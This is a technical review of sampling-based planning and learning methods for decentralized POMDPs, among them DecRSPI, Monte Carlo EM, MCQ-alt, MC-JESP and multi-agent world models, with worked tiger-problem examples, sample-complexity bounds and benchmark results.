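Decentralised rollout sampling policy iteration (DecRSPI) plans for a whole team in advance, using a simulator in place of the model's probability tables. It works on Dec-POMDPs in general, so it doesn't require communication between agents or transition independence. *Rollout Sampling Policy Iteration for Decentralized POMDPs* (Wu, Zilberstein and Chen, 2010) gives robot soccer as an example of a task with good simulators but no usable tables. The algorithm must be able to start the simulator in a chosen state and read the true state, the reward and every agent's observation after each step. A single computer does all the planning, then gives each agent a policy that depends only on that agent's observations.

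Wu and colleagues suggest that a camera above a real field could supply the samples instead. Somebody would then have to put the robots back in position for each of the thousands of rollouts the algorithm uses.

### Layered policies and sampled states

DecRSPI avoids the exponential growth of policy trees by giving each agent a finite-state controller with a separate layer of nodes for each step. Each node has one action and, for every observation, a probability of moving to each node in the next layer. The experiments use three nodes per layer, so an agent has 30 nodes at horizon 10.

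The algorithm starts with random actions and random moves between nodes. To improve them, it estimates how likely the team is to be in each state at each step. It runs the simulator $K$ times under a simple heuristic policy and counts the states, which gives a particle estimate. If two robots share the centre cell at step 4 in three runs out of 20, the estimated probability of that position is 0.15. The algorithm makes a new estimate for each of the three node positions in a layer, so it can prepare different nodes for different situations.

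The heuristic can be a random policy, a handwritten one, the best policy for a team that sees the full state, or a policy from an earlier run of DecRSPI. Mixing several heuristics covers more situations, and the right mixture depends on the problem.

### Improving one agent at a time

DecRSPI works backwards from the last layer, so the later part of the policy is already in place when it improves an earlier layer. For each node position and its state distribution, it takes the agents in turn and keeps the others' policies fixed. One agent's turn has four steps:

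1. For each of the agent's actions, draw $K$ states, simulate one step from each, and sort the outcomes by the observation the agent received.
2. For each observation $o$ and next node $q'$, run $K$ rollouts from those outcomes to the end of the episode. Their average total reward is $\Phi(o,q')$.
3. Choose the probabilities $x(o,q')$ of moving to each node so as to maximise $\sum_{o,q'} \Phi(o,q')\,x(o,q')$, where the probabilities for each observation sum to 1.
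4. This gives one candidate per action. Compare the candidates with further rollouts and keep the best.

The agents take turns until none can improve the value noticeably, or until a fixed number of rounds has passed. The linear program in the third step is easy to solve. Each observation has its own constraint, so it is always optimal to give all the probability to the next node with the highest $\Phi$. The resulting policies therefore need randomness only to break ties.

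The last two steps of the tiger problem show how the turns work. Suppose that the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door and that both agents plan to listen and then open the door opposite the sound. Agent 1's turn comes first. With agent 2's plan fixed, these are the exact values that the rollouts would estimate if agent 1 heard a sound from the left:

| Agent 1's next node | Expected reward on the last step |
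|---|---|
| Open right | −12.2 |
| Listen | −7.5 |
| Open left | −78.3 |

Agent 1 therefore switches to listening after this sound, and also after a sound from the right. Agent 2's partner now always listens, so Agent 2's expected reward is −7.5 for opening a door and −2 for listening, and it switches to listening too. The pair ends with the best two-step policy, which is to listen twice.

Planning for three steps is harder because the state distributions leave out what the agents have observed. In the tiger problem, each door is equally likely to hide the tiger at every step, whatever the agents do, so every distribution is 50/50 apart from sampling noise. The best three-step policy needs a second-layer node for an agent that has already heard the tiger on the left. At this node, the agent listens again, and it then opens the right door only if it hears the tiger on the left a second time.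 From a 50/50 start, two agents with this plan average −5.8 on the last step, compared with −2 for listening. The algorithm would therefore reject the plan, although it is the right one for agents that have both heard the tiger on the left once.

Taking turns saves a great deal of computation. An exhaustive planner that kept three policies per agent would consider every way to choose an action and then a next policy for each observation. With six actions and eight observations, there are $6 \times 3^8 = 39{,}366$ candidates per agent and about 1.5 billion pairs. In one turn, DecRSPI estimates $6 \times 8 \times 3 = 144$ values with 20 rollouts each, then compares six candidates with another 20 rollouts each, for a total of 3,000 rollouts.

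Memory grows in proportion to the horizon and the number of agents. Planning time grows with the square of the horizon, because a longer horizon means more layers to improve and longer rollouts. It grows linearly with the number of agents, excluding simulator time.

### How many rollouts are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of rollouts that guarantees a given accuracy for one policy. If total rewards lie within a range of width $V_\Delta$, the average of $K$ rollouts exceeds the true value by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$, provided that

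$$K \ge \frac{V_\Delta^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

For a range of 100, an error of 5 and 95% confidence, the formula gives $10{,}000 \times 2.996 / 50$, or about 600 rollouts. Wu and colleagues used 20 in most of their experiments, which guarantees only an error below about 27 at the same confidence. The formula bounds errors in one direction only; bounding them in both takes 738 rollouts. Keeping 1,000 estimates within 5 of their true values simultaneously takes about 2,120 rollouts per estimate.

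These figures allow for the worst case, in which rewards fall only at the two ends of the range. If the total reward has a standard deviation of 10, the average of 20 rollouts is typically within about 2 points of its true value. The tiger problem is closer to the worst case. In the example above, listening is better than opening the right door by 4.7 points, but with 20 rollouts of each, opening the door would appear better more than a third of the time.

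Wu and colleagues give three reasons why they cannot derive a useful error bound for the whole algorithm. The state distributions come from heuristics that may suit the problem poorly. Improving one agent at a time can end at a poor Nash equilibrium. Errors can also accumulate over the horizon, because the algorithm evaluates each layer using the later layers it has already built.

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) addresses the second problem for planners that have the full model. In its example, two agents each choose $a$ or $b$. The team earns 2 if both choose $a$, 6 if both choose $b$ and −10 otherwise. If agent 2 chooses $a$ 90% of the time, agent 1 expects $0.9(2) - 0.1(10) = 0.8$ from $a$ and −8.4 from $b$, so it chooses $a$ and the team stays at 2.

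Sinha and colleagues replace the average reward with $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]$, where $X$ is the total reward. This gives high rewards extra weight. With $\lambda = 1$, action $a$ scores 1.9 and action $b$ scores 3.7, so agent 1 chooses $b$, agent 2 follows, and the team earns 6. The method gradually reduces $\lambda$ until it maximises the ordinary average. It also changes policies only partway at each step so that the team keeps visiting a range of situations. It performed about as well as leading planners on several standard benchmarks, but it still guarantees only a local optimum.

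### DecRSPI on the benchmarks

Wu and colleagues tested DecRSPI on three two-robot problems with horizons of up to 100 steps. In the first, the robots try to spend as much time as possible in the same cell of a 3 × 3 grid. In the second, they push boxes. The third is a Mars rover problem with 256 states, six actions and eight observations per robot. They compared DecRSPI with distributed gradient descent, the method of Peshkin and colleagues, and with PBIP-IPG, the best existing planner for these problems, which uses the complete model.

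DecRSPI outperformed gradient search by a wide margin on all three problems. On the grid and rover problems, its policies were nearly as good as the planner's. It was also much faster than the planner. On the rover problem at horizon 20, it took 49.8 seconds, whereas the planner could take 14,947 seconds, about 300 times as long.

The gap to the planner was larger on box pushing, where the robots depend on each other in more complicated ways. The number of rollouts partly explains this. At horizon 20, results on the other two problems stopped improving after about 10 rollouts per estimate, but box pushing needed about 40. With 40, the result was very close to the planner's.

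In both comparisons, the methods had different information. Gradient learners use only their own histories and the shared reward, while DecRSPI has access to the state and can return to it. In these tests, DecRSPI also relied on the model for 45% of its state distributions, for which it used policies that Wu and colleagues had obtained by solving the fully observable version of each problem from its tables. A user who has only a simulator would have to learn such policies first or do without them.

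The sensor test used only random heuristics. Wu and colleagues adapted it from a test by Zhang and colleagues, but the sensors in Wu's version cannot exchange messages. As in the original, at least three of the four sensors around a target's cell must track the target at the same time to hit it. But here two hits capture a target, and each capture earns the team 10 points.

With 20 sensors, there are about 3.5 billion joint actions and 1.1 trillion joint observations. DecRSPI still produced policies for horizon 10 that were much better than those from gradient search. Its planning time, excluding simulation, grew linearly with the number of sensors. The team's reward fell as the number of sensors grew, with more cells for the targets to move in and more chances for the sensors to miscoordinate.

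### Treating reward as a probability

Layered policies do not suit tasks without a fixed end, because they need a new layer for every step. An alternative is to give each agent one small controller and adjust its probabilities by expectation maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. *Anytime Planning for Decentralized POMDPs using Expectation Maximization* (Kumar and Zilberstein, 2010, online since 2012) applied EM to Dec-POMDPs with a known model.

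They first rescale every reward to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\hat R = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

Now imagine that the team plays for a random number of steps, stopping at step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. At the end it either succeeds or fails, and its chance of success is the rescaled reward of the last step. For controllers with parameters $\psi$, the overall probability of success is

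$$L(\psi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\hat R_t].$$

Substituting the definition of $\hat R$ and rearranging gives

$$V(\psi) = \frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,L(\psi) + R_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The value increases linearly with the probability of success, so the same policy maximises both. The random stopping time has the same effect as the discount factor.

EM alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability of each sequence of nodes, actions and observations, given that the team succeeded. The second sets each probability in the controllers to the frequency of the corresponding choice in successful runs. No iteration lowers the value, so a user can stop at any time and keep the current policy. But EM may end at a local optimum.

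With a known model, the first step takes a lot of computation because it covers every combination of states and controller nodes. For two agents, the computation grows as $N^4S^2A^2Y^2$, where $N$, $S$, $A$ and $Y$ are the numbers of nodes, states, actions and observations. On the Mars rover problem with three nodes per agent, that is about 12 billion terms.

### Monte Carlo EM

Wu, Zilberstein and Jennings (2013), in *Monte-Carlo Expectation Maximization for Decentralized POMDPs*, replace this calculation with sampled runs. The simulator plays out the current joint policy, and the algorithm records each agent's nodes, actions and observations along with the rewards. The reward at step $t$ has weight

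$$w_t = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\, \hat R_t.$$

The algorithm gives each choice in a run a weight equal to the sum of the weights of the reward it produced and all later rewards. The new probability of action $a$ in node $q$ is the total weight of the agent's choices of $a$ there, divided by the total weight of all its action choices there. The algorithm updates the probabilities of starting nodes and of moves between nodes in the same way.

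Take the tiger problem with $\gamma = 0.9$. Rewards run from −101 to 20, so $\hat R = (R+101)/121$. Suppose that both agents listen at first, and that agent 1 hears the tiger on the left and moves to a node where it opens the right door or listens with equal probability. In four sampled runs, the second step goes as follows:

| Run | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Reward | Rescaled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
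| 1 | Opens right | Opens right, finding treasure | 20 | 1.000 | 0.0900 |
| 2 | Opens right | Opens left | −100 | 0.008 | 0.0007 |
| 3 | Listens | Listens | −2 | 0.818 | 0.0736 |
| 4 | Listens | Opens right, finding treasure | 9 | 0.909 | 0.0818 |

Opening the right door has a total weight of $0.0900 + 0.0007 = 0.0907$, and listening has $0.0736 + 0.0818 = 0.1554$. The new probability of opening the right door is therefore $0.0907/0.2461$, or 37%, down from 50%. The experiments used 1,000 runs per update, far more than this example.

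The example also shows how rescaling can slow learning. Because the worst possible reward is −101, a reward of 20 has only 22% more weight than a reward of −2. A very low minimum reward, even if it is rare, gives ordinary good and bad outcomes similar weights.

The first step has a more serious problem. Both agents listened at the start of all four runs, so the update sets the probability of listening there to 1. If the algorithm sampled only from the current policy, neither agent would ever again start by opening a door. Wu and colleagues therefore add exploration. With probability 0.1, an agent takes its action from a heuristic, such as the best policy for a team that sees the state. The algorithm then multiplies the run's weight by the probability that the current controller would have made the same choice. It also steers agents towards controller nodes they have rarely visited.

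### Small benchmarks and 2,500 traffic gates

Wu and colleagues compared Monte Carlo EM with Kumar and Zilberstein's version on six problems, using three nodes per agent and a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives the best value from ten random starts and the running time.

| Problem | Monte Carlo EM | Time | EM with the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 9.75 | 17 s | 9.05 | under 1 s |
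| Tiger | −10.86 | 18 s | −19.99 | under 1 s |
| Recycling robots | 59.45 | 18 s | 62.17 | 5 s |
| Meeting on a 2 × 2 grid | 7.34 | 26 s | 7.42 | 42 s |
| Box pushing | 59.76 | 32 s | 39.83 | 1,320 s |
| Mars rover | 7.65 | 187 s | 9.96 | 9,450 s |

Sampling was slower on the smallest problems and far faster on the largest. It also produced better policies on three of the six problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the heuristics. Those heuristics again came from solving the fully observable problem, so the sampled version used helpful information that the other method did not.

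Both methods achieve low values on the tiger problem. Always listening earns $-2/(1-0.9) = -20$, almost exactly what EM with the model achieved. Repeating the best three-step policy would earn about 13, but a three-node controller cannot carry it out because it needs one node to open each door, and the one remaining node, which listens, cannot store an earlier sound.

The large-scale test used the traffic grid of Zhang and colleagues, without communication. Each gate observes only the lengths of its own vertical and horizontal queues. With both 100 and 2,500 gates, Monte Carlo EM reached a stable policy in fewer than 20 iterations, and that policy performed as well as a hand-written one that used observations of the whole grid. Without exploration and weighted sampling, EM improved very slowly on the smaller grid and obtained no reward on the larger one.

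The failure occurs because a run in which no traffic gets through has a weight of zero, so it contributes nothing to the update. If gates open at random, traffic gets through a line of ten gates about once in 1,000 steps. For a line of 50 gates, the chance per step is $2^{-50}$, less than one in a quadrillion.

But the hand-written policy was also the heuristic that guided exploration. The test therefore shows that the method can turn a known central solution into thousands of local policies, but not that it can discover such a solution.

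### From simulated runs to recorded ones

EM can also work from recorded runs when there is no simulator. Amato describes such methods from 2015 onwards. They fit one controller per agent to a log of the team's actions, observations and rewards, and choose the number of nodes from the data. Learning is centralised because it uses every agent's log, but the controllers run separately. In some tests, the controllers outperformed policies hand-written by human experts.

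A later version learned from the logs of ground and aerial robots in search and rescue tasks. The logs recorded whole manoeuvres, such as driving to a waypoint, instead of individual motor commands. This shortened the histories, and the method learned good policies from a small number of runs. It also sampled repeatedly to escape local optima, where earlier versions tended to get stuck.

A log records only the outcomes of the actions the team took. To estimate the outcomes of other actions, a learner needs a world model, usually a neural network that predicts the next observations and the reward from the past and a proposed joint action. The learner can restart the model from any recorded situation and run any number of rollouts, much as DecRSPI does with a simulator.

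A learned model's predictions may be wrong, and running more rollouts does not correct them. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds how far the rollout estimate is from the value in the model, which may be far from the value in the world. *World Models* (2026), a survey, cites a bound on the gap between these two values that grows in proportion to both the rollout length and the one-step error. If a model goes wrong on 1% of steps, 14% of 15-step rollouts contain an error, and so do 63% of 100-step rollouts. A common remedy is to start many short rollouts from recorded situations instead of running a few long ones.

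Planning makes a model's errors matter more. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that a planner may exploit them, giving high values to plans that could never succeed in reality. A search over many policies tends to pick those whose values are overestimated.

### World models that learn alongside the team

Teams that can still practise in the real environment use world models to reduce the number of real steps they need. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou, 2025) reports that one of the earliest world models for teams often needed over a million real steps to reach results that recent ones reach in under 100,000.

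In MA-JEPA (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), each agent keeps its own running summary of what it has seen and done. During training, a central network takes all the agents' summaries and actions and predicts a compact code for each agent's next observation, rather than every detail of it. Each agent then updates its summary with the predicted code exactly as it would with a real one. The agents can therefore practise in imagined rollouts with the same kind of information they will have when they act. The central network is not needed after training.

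Kaplowitz and colleagues tested it on battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit. The table compares its win rates with those of DMAWM, which also uses a world model, and multi-agent PPO, which does not.

| Battle | Real steps | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | Multi-agent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units against 1 | 100,000 | 97.3% | 95.7% | 100% |
| 8 units against 8 | 100,000 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 65.7% |
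| 3 units against 4 | 100,000 | 74.0% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 units against 64 | 200,000 | 78.3% | 75.3% | 0% |
| 6 units against 24 | 400,000 | 66.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

The world models were far ahead on the last three battles, though with budgets this small, the zeros mainly indicate slow learning. Results also varied a lot between the few training runs, especially for DMAWM in the last battle.

MA-JEPA was weaker in the battle of three against four, where units must repeatedly approach, hit and retreat to win. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect that this pattern lasts longer than the imagined rollouts, so the agents rarely see it succeed. Shortening rollouts to limit prediction errors can therefore hide the benefit of a long tactic.

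### World models from fixed data

A team learning from a fixed log cannot test a doubtful prediction in the environment. *Puzzle it Out* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a model called LOGO for this setting. It predicts each agent's next observation, which is easier than predicting the whole state, and then reconstructs the state and reward from the combined predictions. A second part of the network predicts the state directly. The learner uses a predicted step less often when the two state predictions disagree.

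A poor model can be worse than none. On one StarCraft task, a standard offline method scored 16.8 from the log alone, 15.6 with extra data from an earlier world model called MAMBA, and 19.1 with data from LOGO. Li and colleagues also varied the length of the imagined rollouts:

| Rollout length | MAMBA | LOGO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| 10 steps | 18.1 | 18.5 |
| 15 steps | 16.9 | 18.7 |
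| 20 steps | 16.0 | 18.6 |

MAMBA's results got worse beyond ten steps, while LOGO's stayed about level. LOGO's one-step reward error was less than a tenth of MAMBA's, which fits the bound on accumulated errors. Using doubtful steps less often also worked better than the more common remedy of subtracting a penalty from their predicted rewards, and raised scores by 10% to 15% on three simulated robots.

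LOGO's training data include the true state, which a team's logs would often lack. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the agents' observations, actions and shared rewards. A recurrent network combines all the agents' histories into an estimate of the hidden state. Several world models then learn from the same data, and the differences between them represent what the data leave uncertain. Each imagined rollout uses one of these models, chosen at random, so a policy has to do well across all of them. The finished policies use only local histories.

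Xiong and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the value lost by planning in the learned models instead of the real world:

$$\text{regret} \le 2\mathcal{R}_{\max}\sqrt{1 - \exp\left(-\frac{C\,\mathcal{I}}{1-\gamma}\right)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ measures how far the models' predictions are from the true probabilities, averaged over the recorded situations. The coefficient $C$ measures how much more often some situations arise under a policy than in the log, and $\mathcal{R}_{\max}$ sets the scale of the rewards. If $\mathcal{I}$ falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of recorded steps, and $C$ stays bounded, the expected regret shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

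With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C = 10$, the error must fall to about 0.00001 before the bound drops to a tenth of its maximum. If a good policy depends on situations that the log never contains, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no useful guarantee, however accurate the models are elsewhere.

The experiments used three simulated robots, each controlled jointly by several agents, and four kinds of log for each robot. The method had the highest score in eight of the twelve cases and the second highest in the rest. Its lead was largest on a walking robot with a log that mixed good and bad behaviour, where it scored 64 and the next best method scored 27. When the log came from an expert, copying the recorded actions worked better than the method on two of the three robots, scoring 106 against 85 on the walking robot. Logs of random behaviour from that robot were of little use to any method, and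 the best score was 2.

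## Taking turns to learn, and how many samples it needs

A team with no model can still use Nair and colleagues' scheme of alternating best responses if its members learn those responses from experience. Banerjee, Lyle and colleagues developed this idea in *Sample Bounded Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012). In their algorithm, Monte Carlo Q alternating (MCQ-alt), one agent learns while the others follow fixed policies. The learner uses only its own actions, its own observations and the shared reward, and it does not need the reward to follow its finished policy.

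### What the learner estimates

If agent 2 follows a fixed policy $\pi_2$ while agent 1 learns, agent 1 faces a single-agent problem whose hidden state consists of the true state $s$ and agent 2's local history $h_2$. Agent 1 therefore avoids the shifting data of concurrent Q-learning.

Two functions describe everything agent 1 can experience. With $\mathbf{a} = \langle a_1, \pi_2(h_2)\rangle$, the expected reward for action $a_1$ after history $h_1$ is

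$$R^*(h_1,a_1) = \sum_{s,h_2} \Pr(s,h_2 \mid h_1)\, R(s,\mathbf{a}),$$

and the probability that agent 1 then observes $o_1$ is

$$H^*(h_1,a_1,o_1) = \sum_{s,h_2} \Pr(s,h_2 \mid h_1) \sum_{s',o_2} P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})\, O(\langle o_1,o_2\rangle \mid \mathbf{a},s').$$

Agent 1 knows none of the probabilities on the right, but it can estimate both functions directly. It averages the rewards it has received for each pair of history and action to get $\hat R$, and counts how often each observation followed to get $\hat H$. It then works backwards from the last step:

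$$Q(h_1,a_1) = \hat R(h_1,a_1) + \sum_{o_1} \hat H(h_1,a_1,o_1)\, \max_{a'} Q(h_1',a').$$

The algorithm decides when these estimates are good enough by marking histories as "known":

1. A history that leads to the last decision becomes known once the agent has tried every action there $N$ times.
2. A shorter history becomes known once all the continuations that the agent has encountered are known.
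3. After an unknown history, the agent takes the action it has tried least often. After a known one, it takes the action with the highest Q value.
4. When the empty history at the start of an episode becomes known, the agent fixes its policy and signals to the next agent to start learning.

This signal is a form of communication during learning. Banerjee suggested in a later paper that a third party could pass it on and then leave before the team starts using its learned policies. The longer workshop version, *Solving Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs by Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, notes that teams of more than two must also agree on the order of turns beforehand. Every agent must know the numbers of states, actions and observations, and the size of the largest reward. MCQ-alt therefore needs slightly more than strictly decentralised training allows.

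### How many visits the theory asks for

Let $\epsilon$ be the error that the learner tolerates in the value of its best response, and $\delta$ the probability of exceeding it. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the following number of visits to each final pair of history and action is enough:

$$N = \max\left(|S|^2|\Omega|^{T-1}, \frac{4}{\rho}\right) \frac{(4R_{\max}T|S|)^2\,|\Omega|^{T+1}}{\epsilon^2}\, \ln\frac{16|S|^2|\Omega|^T\beta}{\delta}.$$

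Here $|A|$ and $|\Omega|$ are the numbers of actions and observations of one agent, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $\beta$ is the number of history-action pairs across all history lengths. $\rho$ is the probability of the least likely combination of hidden state and partner history, given what the learner has seen.

The number of visits grows exponentially with the horizon because each reward the learner sees could have come from any of up to $|S||\Omega|^{T-1}$ combinations of state and partner history, and the proof requires the sample to contain enough of each.

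In the tiger problem at horizon 3, $R_{\max}$ is 101 and $\beta$ is $3(1+6+36) = 129$. With a tolerance of 1 point and a failure probability of 0.1, and leaving out the $4/\rho$ term, the formula gives

$$N = 16 \times (4 \times 101 \times 3 \times 2)^2 \times 16 \times \ln(660{,}480) \approx 2 \times 10^{10}.$$

There are 36 histories of two actions and two sounds, and three possible actions after each, which makes 108 history-action pairs. The learner must visit each pair 20 billion times, which takes over two trillion episodes for a single turn. A simulator that ran a million episodes a second would take 25 days.

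Banerjee and colleagues set the $4/\rho$ term aside because it did not appear to dominate in their test problems, but it does dominate if the partner listens twice. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice must allow for the case where the tiger is on the right and the partner has also heard it on the left twice. That case has a probability of about 0.0007, so $4/\rho$ is about 5,900 instead of 16, and the requirement rises to about $7 \times 10^{12}$ visits per pair.

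These figures greatly overstate what the learner needs. While the partner's policy is fixed, each visit to a pair draws a new hidden state and partner history from the same distribution. The rewards are therefore independent samples of the same quantity, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of their average however many histories the partner could have. For the same tolerance and failure probability, about 7 million visits per pair are enough, roughly 3,000 times fewer than 20 billion. The number of pairs still grows exponentially with the horizon.

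The original proof also assumes that the rewards from all remaining steps add up to at most $R_{\max}$, although their sum can be larger. Slack elsewhere in the formula compensates for this error at horizon 3, but at longer horizons a corrected formula would be larger by a factor of $(T-1)^2/4$.

### What was enough in practice

Banerjee and colleagues tested values of $N$ from 10 to 1,000, with one turn for each agent. On the tiger problem at horizon 3, MCQ-alt found the optimal joint policy in all 50 runs once $N$ reached 200, a hundred-millionth of the number in the formula. At horizon 4 it needed an $N$ of 1,000, and at horizon 5 none of the tested values was enough to find the optimal policy in every run.

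Two concurrent Q-learners, given the same number of episodes, solved horizon 3 only with the budget corresponding to $N = 1{,}000$, and did not solve horizon 4. An agent can choose well long before its value estimates are accurate, which explains much of the gap between theory and practice. For example, in the tiger problem, opening the right-hand door after two sounds from the left can beat listening by several points, so an error of 1 point would not change the choice.

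In a second benchmark, two robots collect rubbish and have to manage their batteries. The errors fell as the horizon grew, even with the same $N$. Between 28% and 48% of histories in this problem can never occur, so the partner has far fewer possible histories than the proof allows for. MCQ-alt again did better than concurrent learning, but it almost always stopped at a joint policy slightly worse than the optimum.

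### Why the starting policy matters

The first learner needs a partner with a fixed policy, and that policy can determine which equilibrium the team reaches. If the partner opens the left door at every step in the tiger problem, the sounds carry no information, so the learner's best response is to open the left door every time too. The pair then stays at the −45 equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

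Kraemer and Banerjee, in *Informed Initial Policies for Learning in Finite Horizon Dec-POMDPs*, consider random restarts unrealistic for a team that learns from experience, because each step of the search is a whole phase of learning. They instead choose a better starting point by having the agents first learn a joint policy that ignores all observations. This policy is a fixed sequence of joint actions, so the agents cannot misjudge what their partners have seen.

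MCQ-alt used the same kind of start. In the tiger problem, the best fixed sequence is to listen at every step, and two turns are enough to get from there to the optimum at horizon 3:

| Stage | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Always listens | Always listens | −6.00 |
| After agent 1's turn | Listens twice, opens a door if its sounds agree | Always listens | −0.28 |
| After agent 2's turn | As before | Listens twice, opens a door if its sounds agree | 5.19 |

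The agents can learn the starting sequence by running Q-learning concurrently, each on its own past actions. If they first announce their action sets and the random seeds they will use to explore, each can also work out what the others are doing and learn values for joint actions. They cannot work out each other's observations this way, because those come from the environment rather than a seed.

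Kraemer and Banerjee then had agents take turns with ordinary Q-learning for a fixed number of episodes, so no stopping signal was needed. The table shows the average gap to the optimal value, as a fraction of that value, at the largest number of episodes tested, which was about 30 million for the tiger problem and 700 million for the others.

| Problem and horizon | Turns, informed start | Concurrent learning | Turns, partner acts at random | Turns, randomly chosen fixed policy |
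|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel, 5 | 0.004 | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.154 |
| Tiger, 3 | 0.000 | 0.157 | 1.054 | 5.863 |
| Tiger, 5 | 0.029 | 0.359 | 1.201 | 5.821 |
| Mars rover, 4 | 0.069 | 0.296 | 0.301 | 0.270 |

The informed start was best in every row, but its advantage took time to appear. On the Mars rover problem at horizon 4, concurrent learning had the smaller error in every test with up to about nine million episodes.

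The errors in the third column are partly due to stopping early. At horizon 3, an error of 1.054 corresponds to a value of −0.28, the middle row of the earlier table. Against a partner that acts at random, agent 1's best response is always to listen, and agent 2 then learns to open a door when the sounds it hears agree. Each agent had only one turn on this problem. With one more, agent 1 would have learned to open doors too, and the team would have reached 5.19. Starting from a randomly chosen fixed policy is worse than starting from random actions because it can lead the team to an equilibrium that further turns cannot improve.

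### Fewer samples for poor actions

MCQ-alt samples poor actions as often as promising ones. *Pruning for Monte Carlo Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Banerjee, 2013) divides each turn into $T+1$ passes so that it can discard poor actions during the turn. Each pass adds $N/(T+1)$ visits to every remaining final pair. After a pass, the learner drops any action whose estimated value is below the best by more than a threshold.

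Early passes can drop only actions near the end of the episode. Later passes can drop actions nearer the start, which removes everything that would have followed them. The threshold shrinks as more data comes in. With a horizon of 3 and a tolerance of 1 point, it is roughly 4 points after the first pass, 2.8 after the second and 2.3 after the third. The last pass drops nothing and brings the surviving pairs up to $N$ visits.

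Banerjee proves that pruning preserves the original guarantee on error and confidence. The savings in episodes, over all the horizons and values of $N$ tested, were:

- 31% to 84% on the tiger problem
- 70% to 91% on the rubbish-collecting robots
- 65% to 78% on box pushing
- 22% to 61% on the Mars rover problem

Pruned learners also sometimes found better policies, for example on the tiger problem at horizon 5. However, the experiments used at most 500 visits per pair, far fewer than the guarantee requires, so the evidence that pruning is safe at these sample sizes is empirical.

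A cruder shortcut requires fewer visits to rare histories, in proportion to how rarely they occur. Banerjee and colleagues found that applying it to histories that occurred in fewer than 3% of episodes cut the episodes needed for the tiger problem at horizon 3 by 81%, with no loss. At horizon 4 it failed badly, and even a cut-off of 1% raised the relative error by about 2. There are 216 histories before the last decision at that horizon, so the average history occurs in less than 0.5% of episodes, and the shortcut leaves nearly all of them with too little data.

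### Searching for an equilibrium with a simulator

The number of possible histories for a partner multiplies as the horizon grows, but a partner that runs a finite-state controller has only as many internal states as its controller has nodes. *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) uses this to compute best responses for tasks with no fixed end. Its algorithm, MC-JESP, needs a simulator it can start from any state. It also needs every agent's controller, so a central computer does the planning.

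From the learner's point of view, the hidden state consists of the true state and the partner's current node. MC-JESP builds the learner's own controller one node at a time:

1. Each node holds a sample of possible hidden states. A Monte Carlo planner called POMCP simulates many futures from this sample and picks an action for the node.
2. The algorithm simulates that action and sorts the resulting hidden states by the observation that the learner would receive.
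3. Each observation leads to a new node, unless an existing node holds a very similar sample or the controller is full. In those cases it leads to the closest existing node.
4. The algorithm expands the nodes that the learner is most likely to reach first.

The learner adopts the new controller only if it achieves a higher value over a million simulated runs. The search ends when a full round of turns brings no improvement. The starting controllers choose actions as if the team shared all its observations, but each agent updates its beliefs using only its own observations.

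You et al. ran 20 starts on each of five benchmarks with a discount factor of 0.9. They compared the results with FB-HSVI, a planner that uses the full model and finds near-optimal policies.

| Problem | Average start | Best of 20 starts | FB-HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | −2.33 | 13.44 | 13.45 |
| Recycling robots | 30.74 | 31.92 | 31.93 |
| Meeting on a 3 × 3 grid | 5.80 | 5.81 | 5.80 |
| Box pushing | 220.94 | 223.84 | 224.43 |
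| Mars rover | 25.89 | 26.45 | 26.94 |

On four of the problems, a single start usually came close to the best known value, but on the tiger problem it took restarts to get a near-optimal policy instead of a poor one. Restarts are practical here because each start took about five to ten minutes on a laptop and used no real episodes.

Giving POMCP more time per decision raised the average result on the tiger problem and made the results less variable, but made exceptionally good results rarer. Errors in the best responses can, by luck, move the search out of a poor equilibrium. Sinha and colleagues designed their risk-seeking planner to escape such equilibria by favouring actions with high possible rewards. In their tests, removing either the risk-seeking or the gradual policy changes made the results clearly worse.

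### When polynomially many samples are enough

Even a single agent with partial observations can need exponentially many samples. For example, a lock with two buttons might open only after the right sequence of 20 presses and give no sign of progress. The agent can only find the right sequence by trial and error, and there are about a million possibilities. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) prove in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* that polynomially many samples are enough if the observations are "weakly revealing", meaning that different probability distributions over the hidden states always produce measurably different distributions of observations. The lock doesn't meet this condition, because the agent observes the same thing whether its presses so far are right or wrong.

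*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) extends the condition to several agents, and allows it to be met by several consecutive observations when one does not reveal enough. *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bounds the number of samples for teams by a polynomial in the size of a set that takes the place of the hidden state. This set can be small or very large, depending on who knows what and when.

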